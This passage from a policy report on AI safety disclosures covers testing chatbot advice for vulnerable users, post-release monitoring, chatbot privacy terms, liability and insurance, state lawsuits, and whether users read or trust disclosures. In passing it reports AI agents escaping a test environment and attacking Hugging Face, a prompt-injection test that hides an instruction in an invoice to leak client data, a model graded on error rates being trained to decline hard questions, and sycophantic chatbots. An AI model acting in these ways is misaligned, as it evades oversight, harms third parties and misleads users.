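| Low vulnerability | 5.1–5.4 | 5.4–5.8 |
| Medium vulnerability | 4.0–4.5 | 4.4–4.9 |
| High vulnerability | 2.8–3.0 | 2.9–3.2 |

For highly vulnerable users, the rating of the same replies fell from about 5 ("safe") to about 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). A developer that tested only for a generic user would have missed this problem and slightly underestimated how safe the advice was for people with few difficulties.

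Users might solve this by telling the chatbot about themselves, so Kempermann and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they added one, three or five facts from the profile to each question and collected new replies. They started either with the facts that ten professionals per theme ranked as most relevant to safe advice or with those that 100 regular AI users per theme said they would be most likely to mention. The extra facts raised the ratings for highly vulnerable users from about 3 to almost 4, but the replies still scored about a point higher when the rater didn't know who the user was.

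The choice of ranking made no significant difference because the two lists were so similar. On average, 4.5 of the top five facts matched for health and 3.75 for finance. People apparently know which facts are relevant, at least when a researcher shows them a list, but they may reveal less in a real conversation.

The size of the effect is uncertain because no human experts checked o3's ratings. Another rater's scores might depend less on the misfortunes in a profile. The direction of the effect is more convincing, since it was the same for all three models and both subjects. It is also unclear why a gap remained in the second experiment. The rater had all 14 facts in each profile, but the chatbot never had more than five. Its replies may have been unsafe because it lacked the other facts, or because it made poor use of the ones it had. Giving it the full profile would help separate these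 explanations. The study also tested 2025 models on single questions, whereas a current chatbot may ask follow-up questions or remember earlier conversations.

The study leaves unclear whether voters also get different answers depending on who they are. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* describes research on this by Adam Berinsky and colleagues, who thought it was too early to draw firm conclusions about bias or accuracy.

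Developers could test advice against a range of user profiles before release, which requires only questions, profiles and competent raters. OpenAI already does something similar for teenagers. But a developer can't know who will use a deployer's product. A debt charity and a private bank could build chatbots on the same model, with the same average safety rating, and expose their users to very different risks.

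### Forecasts and monitoring after release

The best forecast of everyday reliability would come from real tasks chosen at random, instead of the hardest ones. OpenAI's simulation of its staff's coding tasks came close to this. A developer could also run a new model on a random sample of consumer conversations, with personal details removed, and pay specialists to check its answers. If they checked 1,000 answers to health questions and found 5% wrong, the true error rate for such questions would probably lie between about 3.6% and 6.4%.

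Sampling works less well for rare but serious mistakes. To be reasonably sure that a particular mistake happens less than once in 10,000 answers, specialists would have to check about 30,000 answers without finding it. Reports from users and deployers after release are a more practical way to find such mistakes, provided someone investigates the reports.

Even a good forecast goes out of date as people change what they ask. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyzed 250,000 conversations from one week and found that about 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reported that by Election Day the share had risen to more than 5% of US conversations on claude.ai. Suppose a chatbot gets 10% of voting questions wrong and 2% of everything else. The change would raise its overall error rate only from about 2.0%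 to 2.4%, so a developer that watched only that rate could easily miss a tenfold rise in the share of users who got a wrong answer about voting.

Anthropic's election figures cover what people asked and how they used Claude, but not how often Claude was right. Its economic research comes closer to measuring success, because Anthropic (2026) had Claude read anonymised transcripts and estimate how successful it had been at each task. Those estimates may be slightly generous, since in a separate test Mythos 5.1 rated bad behaviour about 0.1 points out of 10 more leniently when told that Claude was responsible. The larger problem is that a transcript usually ends before anyone finds out whether the advice worked, so a conversation in which a user thanks Claude for a wrong tax answer can look successful.

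OpenAI monitors every outside use of Astra that involves tools, but it looks for misaligned behaviour, not factual mistakes. It also keeps tracking its safety categories after launch.

Outsiders can monitor how AI systems handle public facts without the developer's help. In *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, Metaxa and Engler (2026) argue that policymakers and the public need such monitoring to understand how AI affects politics and to have a say in it. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact has started a series of reports on its own AI benchmark. The title of the first, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, suggests that one test isn't enough because answers can change from one day to the next.

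| Claim | When someone can test it | Who is best placed to do so |
|---|---|---|
| It makes fewer errors than the last version on a fixed set of questions | Before release | The developer |
| It admits when a tool isn't working | Before release | The developer |
| Its advice is safe for people in serious debt | Before release with invented profiles, then after release with real use | The developer, with human experts |
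| It gets 5% of users' health questions wrong | As a forecast before release, then by sampling real answers | The developer, with outside checkers |
| It gives the current voting deadline | Repeatedly, after release | Outside monitors and the developer |
| It completes a refund correctly every time | Before customers use it, and after each change | The firm that sells the chatbot |
| It quotes this shop's returns policy correctly | Before customers use it, and after each change | The shop, with the firm's help |

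A developer could publish the health forecast at release and the measured rate three months later. After several releases, readers could judge how far to trust the next forecast by how close the earlier ones came. No forecast from the developer can cover the shop's own documents, though. If the shop extends its returns period from 14 days to 30 and nobody updates the file the chatbot uses, even a model that never misreads a document will give every customer the old 14-day limit.

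## Whether testing can assure data handling and accountability

An eight-person accountancy firm in the United States wants a chatbot to summarise its clients' tax records and draft their returns. The records contain Social Security numbers, incomes and bank details. Before anyone uploads a file, the partners want to know whether a client's details could reach a stranger, and who pays if the chatbot gets a deduction wrong. Testers can answer part of the first question by attacking the chatbot. The rest depends on how the company behind it behaves and what its contract says.

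### Two meanings of privacy

Researchers who test AI usually treat privacy as a property of the model. They check whether it reveals personal information that it learned in training or that a user has shown it. Reuel and colleagues' privacy scores covered only information learned in training. Customers are often thinking of how the company handles their data, including whether their chats influence advertising and what would happen if a court demanded the chats or a hacker stole them.

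To test for memorisation, a developer can plant a made-up record in the training data, such as a client's name followed by an eight-digit reference number. The developer then gives the trained model the name and asks it to continue. A random guess has a one in 100 million chance of being right, so a correct answer is strong evidence that the model memorised the record. Outsiders can't plant records so easily, but they can give a model the opening lines of a real document and compare its continuation with the original.

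Leaks from a user's own files need a different test. The accountancy firm could load folders for two invented clients, hide an instruction in one client's invoice and see whether the chatbot reveals the other's income. The prompt injection tests in system cards work similarly. A clean result in either kind of test shows only that these particular attacks failed.

Suppose two companies run the same model with the same settings. One deletes every chat after 30 days, while the other keeps them all and lets contractors read them. The two chatbots would respond to any prompt in the same way, so a tester couldn't tell which company deletes its chats. Asking the chatbot how long the company keeps chats wouldn't help, because the answer could be out of date or invented.

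Testing a model can occasionally reveal that a company broke a promise not to train on customers' chats. If a customer typed a made-up fact into many chats and the company's next model repeated it, the company probably trained on those chats. But models don't memorise everything they train on, so a model that didn't repeat the fact would be only weak evidence that the company kept its promise.

### What the companies promise

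In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) compared the privacy policies of six American chatbot developers. The Stanford researchers read 28 documents, mostly as they stood in May 2025, and assessed them mainly against California's privacy law. All six companies appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. This includes Anthropic, which had previously asked users to opt in but announced a switch to opt-out in August 2025.

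| Company | Training on consumers' chats | How long it keeps ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Its privacy policy doesn't mention it, but a notice in the chatbot allows it | Indefinitely |
| Anthropic | Unless the user opts out | 30 days for users who opt out, five years for others |
| Google | By default, with an unclear way to opt out | 18 months unless the user changes the setting |
| Meta | By default, with no clear way to opt out | As long as Meta considers necessary |
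| Microsoft | Unless the user opts out | For a limited period |
| OpenAI | Unless the user opts out | Indefinitely in some cases |

Every company also appeared to keep some chats indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations or quality checks. When human reviewers had read a chat, Google disconnected it from the user's account and kept it for three years. Google said it might train on uploaded files, whereas Microsoft excluded the contents of such files from training.

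Business customers usually get better terms than consumers. King and colleagues found that developers typically leave business customers' data out of training. OpenAI, for example, trains on an organisation's data only if the organisation opts in. The accountancy firm's most important privacy decision may therefore be which kind of account to buy. If an employee pastes a client's tax return into a personal account, the consumer terms apply even if the firm pays for a business account.

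A later study, *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026), examined contracts rather than privacy policies. It covered the terms that European consumers had to accept in November 2025 for ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral's Le Chat. For each service, two people separately answered the same 59 questions. Their answers differed 86 times, often because one had missed or misread a clause. An accountant reading the terms alone would have no second reader to catch such mistakes.

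Anthropic's consumer terms had a clause, which a busy reader could miss, that let the company train on any conversation a user had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, even if the user had opted out of training. An accountant who marked a wrong answer as unhelpful could therefore have added a client's finances to the training data.

Only Microsoft's terms stated that chats might be used for advertising. That finding may already be out of date, since OpenAI's *Advertising Terms* (2026), last updated in October, show that OpenAI now sells advertising too. A customer would have to check OpenAI's current privacy policy to see whether chats affect the adverts.

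Pandit and colleagues left out privacy policies that weren't part of the contract, so they couldn't tell whether Google trained on chats. King and colleagues found the answer in Google's privacy policy. Neither team could check what the companies stored or deleted, so the studies are good evidence of what companies allow themselves to do but weaker evidence of their actual practices.

### Practices that surprised users

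In 2025, some ChatGPT users found that chats they had shared with other people were appearing in search results. According to King and colleagues, OpenAI had let search engines index shared chats, and it removed the feature after a public backlash. The researchers found that Amazon's chatbot also made shared chats available for indexing, although without the user's name. An accountant who shares a chat with a colleague probably doesn't expect it to appear in search results.

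Human reviewers have also seen more than users might expect. King and colleagues cite a *Business Insider* investigation in which contractors who reviewed chats for Meta said they routinely saw information that identified users. The reporters identified at least one person from the chats they saw. Even after a company disconnects a chat from an account, a tax question may still contain a name, an employer and an address.

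A court order can prevent a company from keeping its promise to delete data. In May 2025, a federal judge handling copyright suits against OpenAI ordered it to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including output from chats that users had asked it to delete. The order applied to consumer accounts but not to ChatGPT Enterprise, and OpenAI's duty to keep saving new data ended that September. If the accountancy firm had based promises to its own clients on OpenAI's usual deletion period, it could have broken them through no fault of its own.

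### Who pays for a wrong tax return

Suppose the chatbot misreads a figure, nobody at the firm notices, and the client loses $30,000 in penalties and fees. The client hired the accountants, so it would probably claim against them first.

A Canadian case shows why a company is unlikely to avoid responsibility by blaming its chatbot. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could claim the discount after buying his ticket, which contradicted the airline's policy. Air Canada argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and treated the chatbot's answer like anything else on the airline's website. It ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.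 The ruling doesn't bind other courts.

The accountants might then try to recover the money from the developer. If the staff had bought individual ChatGPT subscriptions, OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) would apply. The terms limit OpenAI's total liability to the greater of $100 or the previous 12 months' fees. If eight subscriptions cost $25 a month each, the firm could recover at most $2,400, or 8% of the client's loss. It might get nothing, because the terms also exclude indirect losses and state that customers use the output at their "sole risk". These limits apply only as far as the law allows.

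The same terms contain an indemnity, which requires a business that uses the service to cover OpenAI's costs if a third party brings a claim over that use. If the client sued OpenAI as well as the accountants, the accountants might have to pay OpenAI's lawyers.

Another clause bars customers from using the chatbot's answers about someone in ways that could affect that person legally or materially. OpenAI's examples include credit, insurance, legal and medical decisions. Tax returns aren't on the list, but they have legal and financial consequences for the client, so a firm that prepared them through consumer accounts might be breaking the terms.

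Switching to another consumer chatbot wouldn't have solved the problem. Pandit and colleagues found that none of the six services guaranteed accuracy, even to paying customers, and all six made users responsible for the output. The researchers object that users can't see or control how the model produces that output. This objection is fair for ordinary consumers but somewhat weaker for an accountant, who can check a tax calculation and has a professional duty to do so.

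Larger customers can negotiate, and standard business contracts offer some protection. In late 2023, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that they would defend business customers against certain copyright claims. These promises would help an advertising agency whose AI-written slogan resembled someone else's, but they wouldn't cover the cost of a missed tax deduction.

### Insurance

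The firm might next turn to its insurer. Until recently, many policies didn't mention AI, and the law firm Fenwick explains that insurers dealt with it implicitly. A cyber policy could cover a data breach that involved an AI system, and a policy for technology errors could cover a software failure.

Insurers are becoming more explicit about excluding AI. In January 2026, the organisation that writes standard policy forms for American insurers introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Independent Insurance Agents & Brokers of America's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the definition, which covers any system that is trained on data and can create content such as text, images or code, and so includes chatbots. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that by July,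 a lawyer who handles insurance disputes was seeing more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use the exclusions.

These forms change general liability insurance, which covers harms such as injuries and property damage. An accountant's mistakes normally fall under a separate professional liability policy, so the standard exclusions may not affect a claim over a tax return. But Lathrop GPM's *The AI Coverage Gap* reports that some insurers have introduced broader "absolute" exclusions, which remove cover altogether if AI use is involved. With such an exclusion in its professional policy, the firm could lose cover for a mistake that would have been insured if a junior accountant had made it without AI.

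*AEye on Coverage* (2026), from the law firm Jones Day, notes that several kinds of insurance policy may still cover AI-related losses, such as privacy claims over biometric technology or business interruption after an AI failure, depending on what went wrong. The partners would need to compare their professional, cyber and general policies, and preferably ask the insurer in writing whether using a chatbot for client work affects any of them.

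### Proposed liability laws

New laws could move some of the cost to developers. The CLAIM Act, proposed by Representative Lori Trahan, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

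The accountancy firm's client could count as a third party, since the client has no contract with the developer. If an AI agent broke into the client's bank account, the draft SAFE AI Act would seem to apply. The Act less clearly covers a miscalculated deduction, which may not be an "action against" anyone. The firm might not benefit at all, since it is the developer's customer.

Europe hasn't settled accountability either. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps left when the EU withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the companies that build and use a system.

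### When a safety claim becomes a promise

American states can hold a company to its published claims even when those claims aren't in its contracts. Consumer-protection laws broadly prohibit statements that are likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to their choice. OpenAI's terms exclude its privacy policy from the agreement, so a customer might struggle to sue for breach of contract if OpenAI kept chats longer than stated in the policy. A state attorney general could still sue over the false statement. The same reasoning applies to claims in a system card or on a safety page.

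Regulators have already used such powers over data. King and colleagues report that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, made three companies delete personal information they had used to train AI systems, along with the algorithms. By the time of the study, the agency hadn't brought a privacy case against a large chatbot developer.

Florida has based much of its case against OpenAI on the company's public claims. The *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026), filed in June, quotes a page on which OpenAI calls safety "core to our mission". It also describes adverts aimed at small businesses. One shows ChatGPT helping a family run a 2,000-acre farm, including its business records, and another shows a tamale company using it for pricing and staff problems. The state alleges that these adverts don't disclose that ChatGPT can be wrong. That warning is in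 the terms, but someone who saw only the adverts would miss it.

Florida's complaint partly overstates the evidence that ChatGPT is unreliable. It treats the 45% figure from the European broadcasters' study as a rate of errors and misrepresentation, but that figure also includes problems such as poor sourcing. The study's 20% rate for major accuracy problems still supports the state's point that the adverts were incomplete. *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, by EPIC, a privacy group that supports the suit, notes that Florida wants the court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe.

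At least eight more states sued OpenAI in October. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports their claim that the company misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing. The states allege that the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice and coached people to harm themselves or others. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and that outside experts review its policies and the chatbot's behaviour. The incidents in the suits may all date from before August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers.

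California's suit against OpenAI, filed in November, concerns testing itself. In July, AI agents running on OpenAI's experimental models escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, from the California Attorney General's Office, alleges that OpenAI had assured the public it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, but that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. If California wins on this point, developers will have to be as careful in describing their safety procedures as they are in describing their products.

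Three invented sentences show how much the wording matters.

| Published statement | What would make it false |
|---|---|
| "We delete chats within 30 days of your request." | The company keeps them for longer |
| "In our tests, no attack succeeded in 110 scenarios." | The company misreported the tests |
| "Our chatbot is safe." | A court would first have to decide what a reasonable customer took "safe" to mean |

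The sentence about tests could remain true even if attackers robbed a customer the next day. The sentence about deletion is more useful to the accountancy firm because it covers the firm's own records and the company largely controls whether it stays true. Data handling is therefore better suited to an enforceable promise than reliability, even though no model test can check how a company handles data.

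Such a promise can be enforced only if someone discovers that the company broke it, which usually takes a leak, a whistleblower or an investigator with legal powers. Even then, a state may collect a penalty without repaying the firm. And if every precise statement carries a legal risk, a cautious developer may prefer to publish vague statements or none at all.

### Where the firm would find its answers

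The partners' questions lead to at least five kinds of document.

| Question | Document | What the firm would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Can a malicious invoice make the chatbot leak client records? | System card | How the model resisted similar attacks, though not in this firm's set-up |
| Will the company train on our records? | Contract | Usually not, for a business account |
| How long does it keep them, and who can read them? | Privacy policy and linked pages | Periods and exceptions, some of them vague |
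| Does it protect its servers properly? | Security certificate | An auditor's view of its security controls |
| What can we recover if it makes a mistake? | Contract | Under OpenAI's consumer terms, a year's fees or $100 |
| Will our own insurer pay the rest? | Insurance policy | Whether an AI exclusion applies |
| How often will it get a deduction wrong? | None | The firm would have to test it on past returns |
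| May we give it client records at all? | None | The answer depends on tax law and the client's consent |

The last question could be the most urgent, because US law makes it a crime for tax preparers to knowingly or recklessly disclose a client's return information unless the client consents or an exception applies. A developer can't answer this question in a system card because it doesn't know what the firm's clients have agreed to.

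The SOC 2 report, a common security certificate in the United States, gives an auditor's assessment of a company's controls. Every SOC 2 report covers security, but the company chooses whether to include privacy. A report without the privacy part might show that hackers would have trouble reaching the records, but not how many employees can read them.

### Whether to gather the answers in one place

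People who would keep these matters out of safety disclosures have a good practical argument. A system card describes a model at release, but companies can change their data practices and terms at any time. OpenAI promises 30 days' notice before changing its terms in ways that materially harm customers, but other changes take effect as soon as it posts them. Customers also use the same model under different terms, through consumer accounts, business accounts and other companies' products. A single retention period in a card would be wrong for many readers, and a developer could be sued over a sentence its safety team had copied from an old policy.

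The opposing argument is that customers can't reasonably put the answers together themselves. King and colleagues had to read six OpenAI documents to understand how the company used chats. They found this hard even as researchers and thought it might be "practically impossible" for consumers. NTIA had made a similar complaint in 2024, comparing inconsistent model and system cards to dense privacy notices that leave users to do the work. Privacy laws require companies to publish privacy policies, but no general rule requires them to present their retention periods, liability caps and error rates together.

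But if all this were added to a system card, the people who need it probably wouldn't see it. King and colleagues think consumers are very unlikely to know about model cards or to look there for privacy information. Pandit and colleagues don't think it reasonable to expect the general public to rely on model and system cards to judge a service's quality. Both studies support putting clearer information where customers already sign up or change their settings.

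NTIA suggested publishing the same information at several levels of detail, with a short standard label for the general public. King and colleagues propose a privacy-focused version of Anthropic's Transparency Hub, the website where it summarises its safety work. A developer could combine these ideas in a dated page with a column for each type of account. The page would list the retention period, the rule on training, who can read chats and the limit on compensation, with a link to the clause behind each answer. The system card could link to this page, and the developer could update the page without changing the test results.

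This seems better than leaving the information scattered or printing it in the card. The developer already knows its own answers, so the main work is keeping them current and having lawyers check them. The developer could also make the page part of the contract, which would let the accountancy firm enforce a deletion promise itself instead of waiting for an attorney general. The partners would still have to ask their insurer about AI exclusions and their clients for permission to upload the records.

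## Whether ordinary users would read, understand and trust a disclosure

The card that Anthropic published for Fable 5.1 is about 390,000 characters long, or roughly 65,000 words. At 240 words a minute, it would take about four and a half hours to read, not counting time spent studying the charts. The shop owner would not learn from it who pays for a mistaken refund.

The card opens with a four-page summary that takes five or six minutes to read. Some of it would be useful to an owner, such as the finding that the model makes fewer false claims to have finished a task than earlier models did. But page 3 uses the term "helpful-only variant", which Anthropic doesn't define until page 12. The owner could instead give the whole file to a chatbot and ask about customer service. That would take a minute, though the chatbot might answer wrongly, and it couldn't supply anything Anthropic had left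 out. Length is therefore a smaller obstacle than it was a few years ago. The harder problems are getting people to look at all and giving them something they can believe and act on.

### The dispute over mandatory disclosure

For decades, lawmakers have required companies to disclose information to customers about products ranging from mortgages to breakfast cereal. The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that this mostly fails. Any one notice might take only a few minutes to read, but people receive so many that they sensibly ignore nearly all of them. Simplifying each notice would still leave too many to read. Those who do read a notice often lack the background to use it. Lawmakers keep adding more because disclosure costs the government little and attracts less opposition than a ban.

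Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil are more hopeful. In *Full Disclosure* (2007) they argue that disclosure works when the information is simple, comparable between products and available at the moment of choice. They add that companies must notice customers responding and find it worthwhile to improve. A hygiene grade in a restaurant window meets these conditions, because a customer can see a C before sitting down and eat next door instead. A shop owner who signs up for a chatbot on a software firm's website sees no grade there, and the system card is on the model developer's site.

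### Restaurant hygiene grades

Los Angeles's restaurant grades became the standard example of successful disclosure. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens, and a month later the county voted to require restaurants to display their inspection grades. Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), matched inspection results to tax records for 13,544 restaurants. Before the grades, a restaurant's revenue didn't respond to changes in its hygiene score. Afterwards, an A brought in about 5% more revenue than a B, and inspection scores rose by about 5%. They also reported that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%.

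*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that people had cited the fall in admissions in 61% of the debates the researchers identified over whether to introduce grades elsewhere. The original study had used hospital data for 1995 to 1999, and Ho and colleagues collected data for 1983 to 2009. The longer record showed that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state before grading began, and that admissions had been falling since a peak in 1994. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the other Southern California counties, none of which changed its restaurant grading in those years, they found the same apparent effect.

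Ho and colleagues' corrected estimate compares changes in Los Angeles with changes in the rest of Southern California. Food-borne admissions fell by about 17% in both places. Admissions for other digestive illnesses, which restaurant hygiene shouldn't affect, rose by about 8% in Los Angeles and 9% elsewhere. After adjusting for those other illnesses, food-borne admissions in Los Angeles rose by 1% or 2% relative to the rest of the region, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

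Jin and Leslie accepted that the corrected model was more trustworthy, but suggested that the Los Angeles grades might have improved hygiene across the region. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) reply in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* that the region covers more than 55,000 square miles and that the outbreak seems to have come mainly from one large egg ranch. The outbreak is the more convincing explanation because admissions across the region had been falling for several years before Los Angeles introduced its grades.

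Restaurant grades may well have changed how customers spent their money and how restaurants scored on inspections, since nobody in this exchange overturned those results. But there is no longer good evidence that grades made people healthier. A published error rate for chatbots could similarly move customers from one company to another without reducing the harm from wrong answers.

Grades can also mislead when the testing behind them is poor. In *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), Ho studied more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten jurisdictions and found serious flaws, including inflated grades in San Diego and large differences between inspectors in New York. He suggested publishing the probability that a restaurant would earn an A if inspected on another day. The same idea would suit chatbots, whose answers can change from one day to the next.

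Companies may also improve the score instead of the service. Ho and colleagues cite research concluding that report cards for heart surgery did more harm than good because of how hospitals selected their patients. A hospital can lower its death rate by turning away the sickest people. Similarly, a developer judged on its error rate could train its model to decline hard questions. This is another reason to publish the share of declined questions next to the share of wrong answers.

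*Incomplete Disclosure* (Bederson, Jin and colleagues, 2016) found that after Maricopa County in Arizona let restaurants choose whether to publish their grades, only 58% of inspections led to a grade online. In Los Angeles, the difference between compulsory and voluntary display was small, but Jin and Leslie note that restaurants there may have expected display to become compulsory soon.

### Privacy labels on apps

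App privacy labels resemble AI disclosures more closely, because they describe software and its developers fill them in. Apple introduced them in December 2020 and Google followed in 2022. Each label lists the kinds of data an app collects in a standard format, and appears on the page where people download the app. In principle, the labels meet Fung, Graham and Weil's conditions.

The labels have had trouble with accuracy. In 2023 the Mozilla Foundation compared the labels of 40 popular apps in Google's store with the apps' privacy policies and found discrepancies in nearly 80% of them. Mozilla didn't inspect the data leaving the phone, so neither it nor a customer could tell whether the label or the policy was wrong.

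People have also had trouble understanding privacy labels. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2022) interviewed 24 iPhone users about Apple's labels and found that the structure and terms confused them. The labels also weren't connected to the settings for limiting data collection. Twenty-four interviews can't show how common each misunderstanding is, but they suggest some easy improvements. For example, an AI company that discloses that it trains on customers' chats could put the switch that turns this off right beside the disclosure.

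Both weaknesses matter for the Federation of Small Businesses' proposed card, which AI providers would fill in. Without random checks, its answers could contain the same kind of discrepancies that Mozilla found.

### Blank sections in model cards

A standard format helps only if developers complete it. Liang and colleagues (2024) examined 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face. The sections on evaluation, limitations and environmental impact were among the least often completed, according to the summary in *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports*. In Mamirov and colleagues' later sample of 100 cards, about 60% described uses to avoid, although warning about such uses was one of the model card's original purposes.

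What a card covers also depends heavily on who wrote it. Chae and colleagues found that the developer's identity predicted a card's safety terms better than the model's popularity or technical features did. A developer can also change what it discloses between versions. NTIA notes that Meta broke down the training data for its first LLaMA model by source, then described LLaMA 2's only as a new mix of publicly available data. Readers can't tell from a gap like this whether the developer is hiding something or has nothing to report.

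### Experiments with AI labels and short cards

Shorter documents help people who read them. In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) designed a card that sets out an AI system's benefits, risks and safeguards in plain terms, and compared it with a conventional report containing the same kinds of information. The 235 participants included 105 members of the American public. Each read about a supermarket's plans for face recognition at the checkout or cameras that read number plates, then wrote an email asking the company to keep or remove the system. Everyone did the task once with a card and once with a report. Two of the researchers graded the emails without knowing which document the writer had used.

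| Members of the public | Full report | Short card |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of email, out of 5 | 1.91 | 2.92 |
| Average time for the task | 6 min 34 sec | 5 min 26 sec |
| Usability, out of 100 | 49 | 63 |
| Preferred it for the task | 30% | 70% |

AI developers and compliance experts also wrote better emails with the card, so a plain summary can help experts as well as beginners. But the researchers paid people to read the documents, whereas a shop owner has to find the time and a reason to read them. Writing a better email also doesn't necessarily mean making a better decision. The grading rewarded people for using varied arguments from the document, which is easier when a card lists them clearly.

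Bogucka and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which non-experts found short model cards easier to understand than long ones but trusted the AI slightly less after reading them. Lower trust could hurt a company's sales, but it doesn't harm readers if it is justified.

Certification labels give users a verdict instead of an explanation. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski, Benk and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 in Switzerland. Labels increased trust and willingness to use AI for both minor decisions, such as choosing music, and serious ones, such as medical diagnosis. The interviews suggested that a label could ease worries about data more readily than worries about how well the AI performs. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2026), in *Psychology & Marketing*, also reports that certification labels increase adoption by increasing trust.

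Other results are less encouraging. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people to imagine investing an inheritance through an online bank. Each person had one of four advisers: an AI with no quality label, an AI certified as unbiased by a reliable agency, an AI mathematically proven to respect their preferences, or, in the control group, a certified human. The label made almost no difference to trust. Learning whether the investment had succeeded or failed made a large difference, even though one investment is weak evidence of an adviser's quality. The researchers also report higher investments with the mathematically verified adviser, but their abstract lists €10,000 as the amount available to invest and €65,000 as the median investment, so those figures can't both be right.

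One explanation for the mixed results is that a label reassures people only when they start out doubtful. Tausch and colleagues describe a "trust tipping point" above which a label adds nothing. Another explanation is that a label has meaning only for people who recognise it, and people have not grown up with AI certificates as they have with food labels.

In this experiment, the labels clearly affected only how well people thought they understood the adviser. That is a reason to worry that people will read more into a certificate than it covers. A certificate for unbiased processes doesn't guarantee good returns, and a certificate for managing AI doesn't guarantee correct answers about refunds. Researchers could test for this directly by giving shop owners a chatbot with a known error rate, putting a certificate on it for half of them, and counting how many mistakes each group caught.

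### Whether warnings change behaviour

A warning can change what people think of a chatbot without changing how the chatbot affects them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that treated whatever they had done as reasonable. One group saw no banner above the chat. The others saw one of three banners: a notice that the chatbot was AI, a warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, or the same warning with a sentence about harm to relationships.

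The simple AI notice had no detectable effect. The two explicit warnings slightly reduced people's trust in the chatbot and how objective they thought it was, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But people who saw the warnings were about as convinced they had been right, and about as willing to apologise, as people who saw no banner. The experiment can't exclude a small benefit, because the margins of error allow for a reduction of about 0.2 standard deviations in people's belief that they were right. It also tested only a single conversation with GPT-4o, an old model. Still, the researchers reasonably warn of a "false sense of protection", and ask whether the common notice that a chatbot may make mistakes is equally weak.

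More specific information may work better. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which about 1,500 people discussed policy issues with a chatbot. The chatbot persuaded people less when they were told beforehand that it intended to persuade them. Perhaps the warning worked because it described what the chatbot was trying to do in that conversation, not just what chatbots tend to do. If so, "check refund answers, because about one in eight is wrong" should change a shop owner's behaviour more than "this chatbot can make mistakes", though this would need to be tested.

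The same experiment shows why researchers shouldn't take people's word that they read a disclosure. Of those who saw no label, 29.5% said they remembered an AI label, while 79.1% of those who saw the notice about persuasion remembered it. If a developer surveyed its customers and three in ten recalled its safety label, all of those memories might be false.

### Why a clear document may change little

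In the Public Record survey by Anthropic, 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI, compared with 20% for the federal government, 19% for state and local governments, and 43% for independent experts. The question was about making decisions, not reporting facts, so someone who doesn't want a company deciding the future of AI may still believe its test results. But the ranking suggests that trust in a disclosure depends on who writes it, and that people might not trust a government agency's disclosure much more than a company's.

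Clear writing can't make up for distrust. Suppose a shop owner thinks a chatbot is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable, and the developer publishes a low error rate. A reliable chatbot would always get such a rate, but the owner suspects that the developer of an unreliable one would publish the same rate 80% of the time, by choosing easy questions. The owner should raise the chance that the chatbot is reliable from 50% to only 56% (0.5 ÷ 0.9). Rewriting the developer's claim in plainer English would not change that. If the rate came from an independent tester who would report it for an unreliable chatbot only 10% of the time, the chance would rise to 91% (0.5 ÷ 0.55).

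Even readers who distrust a developer can believe its bad news, because it has little reason to invent faults in its own product. They can believe Anthropic's report that its models guess passwords, for example. Known failures may therefore be the most useful thing for a distrusted company to publish. Promises about data can also be credible to customers who don't much trust the company, if those customers can enforce them.

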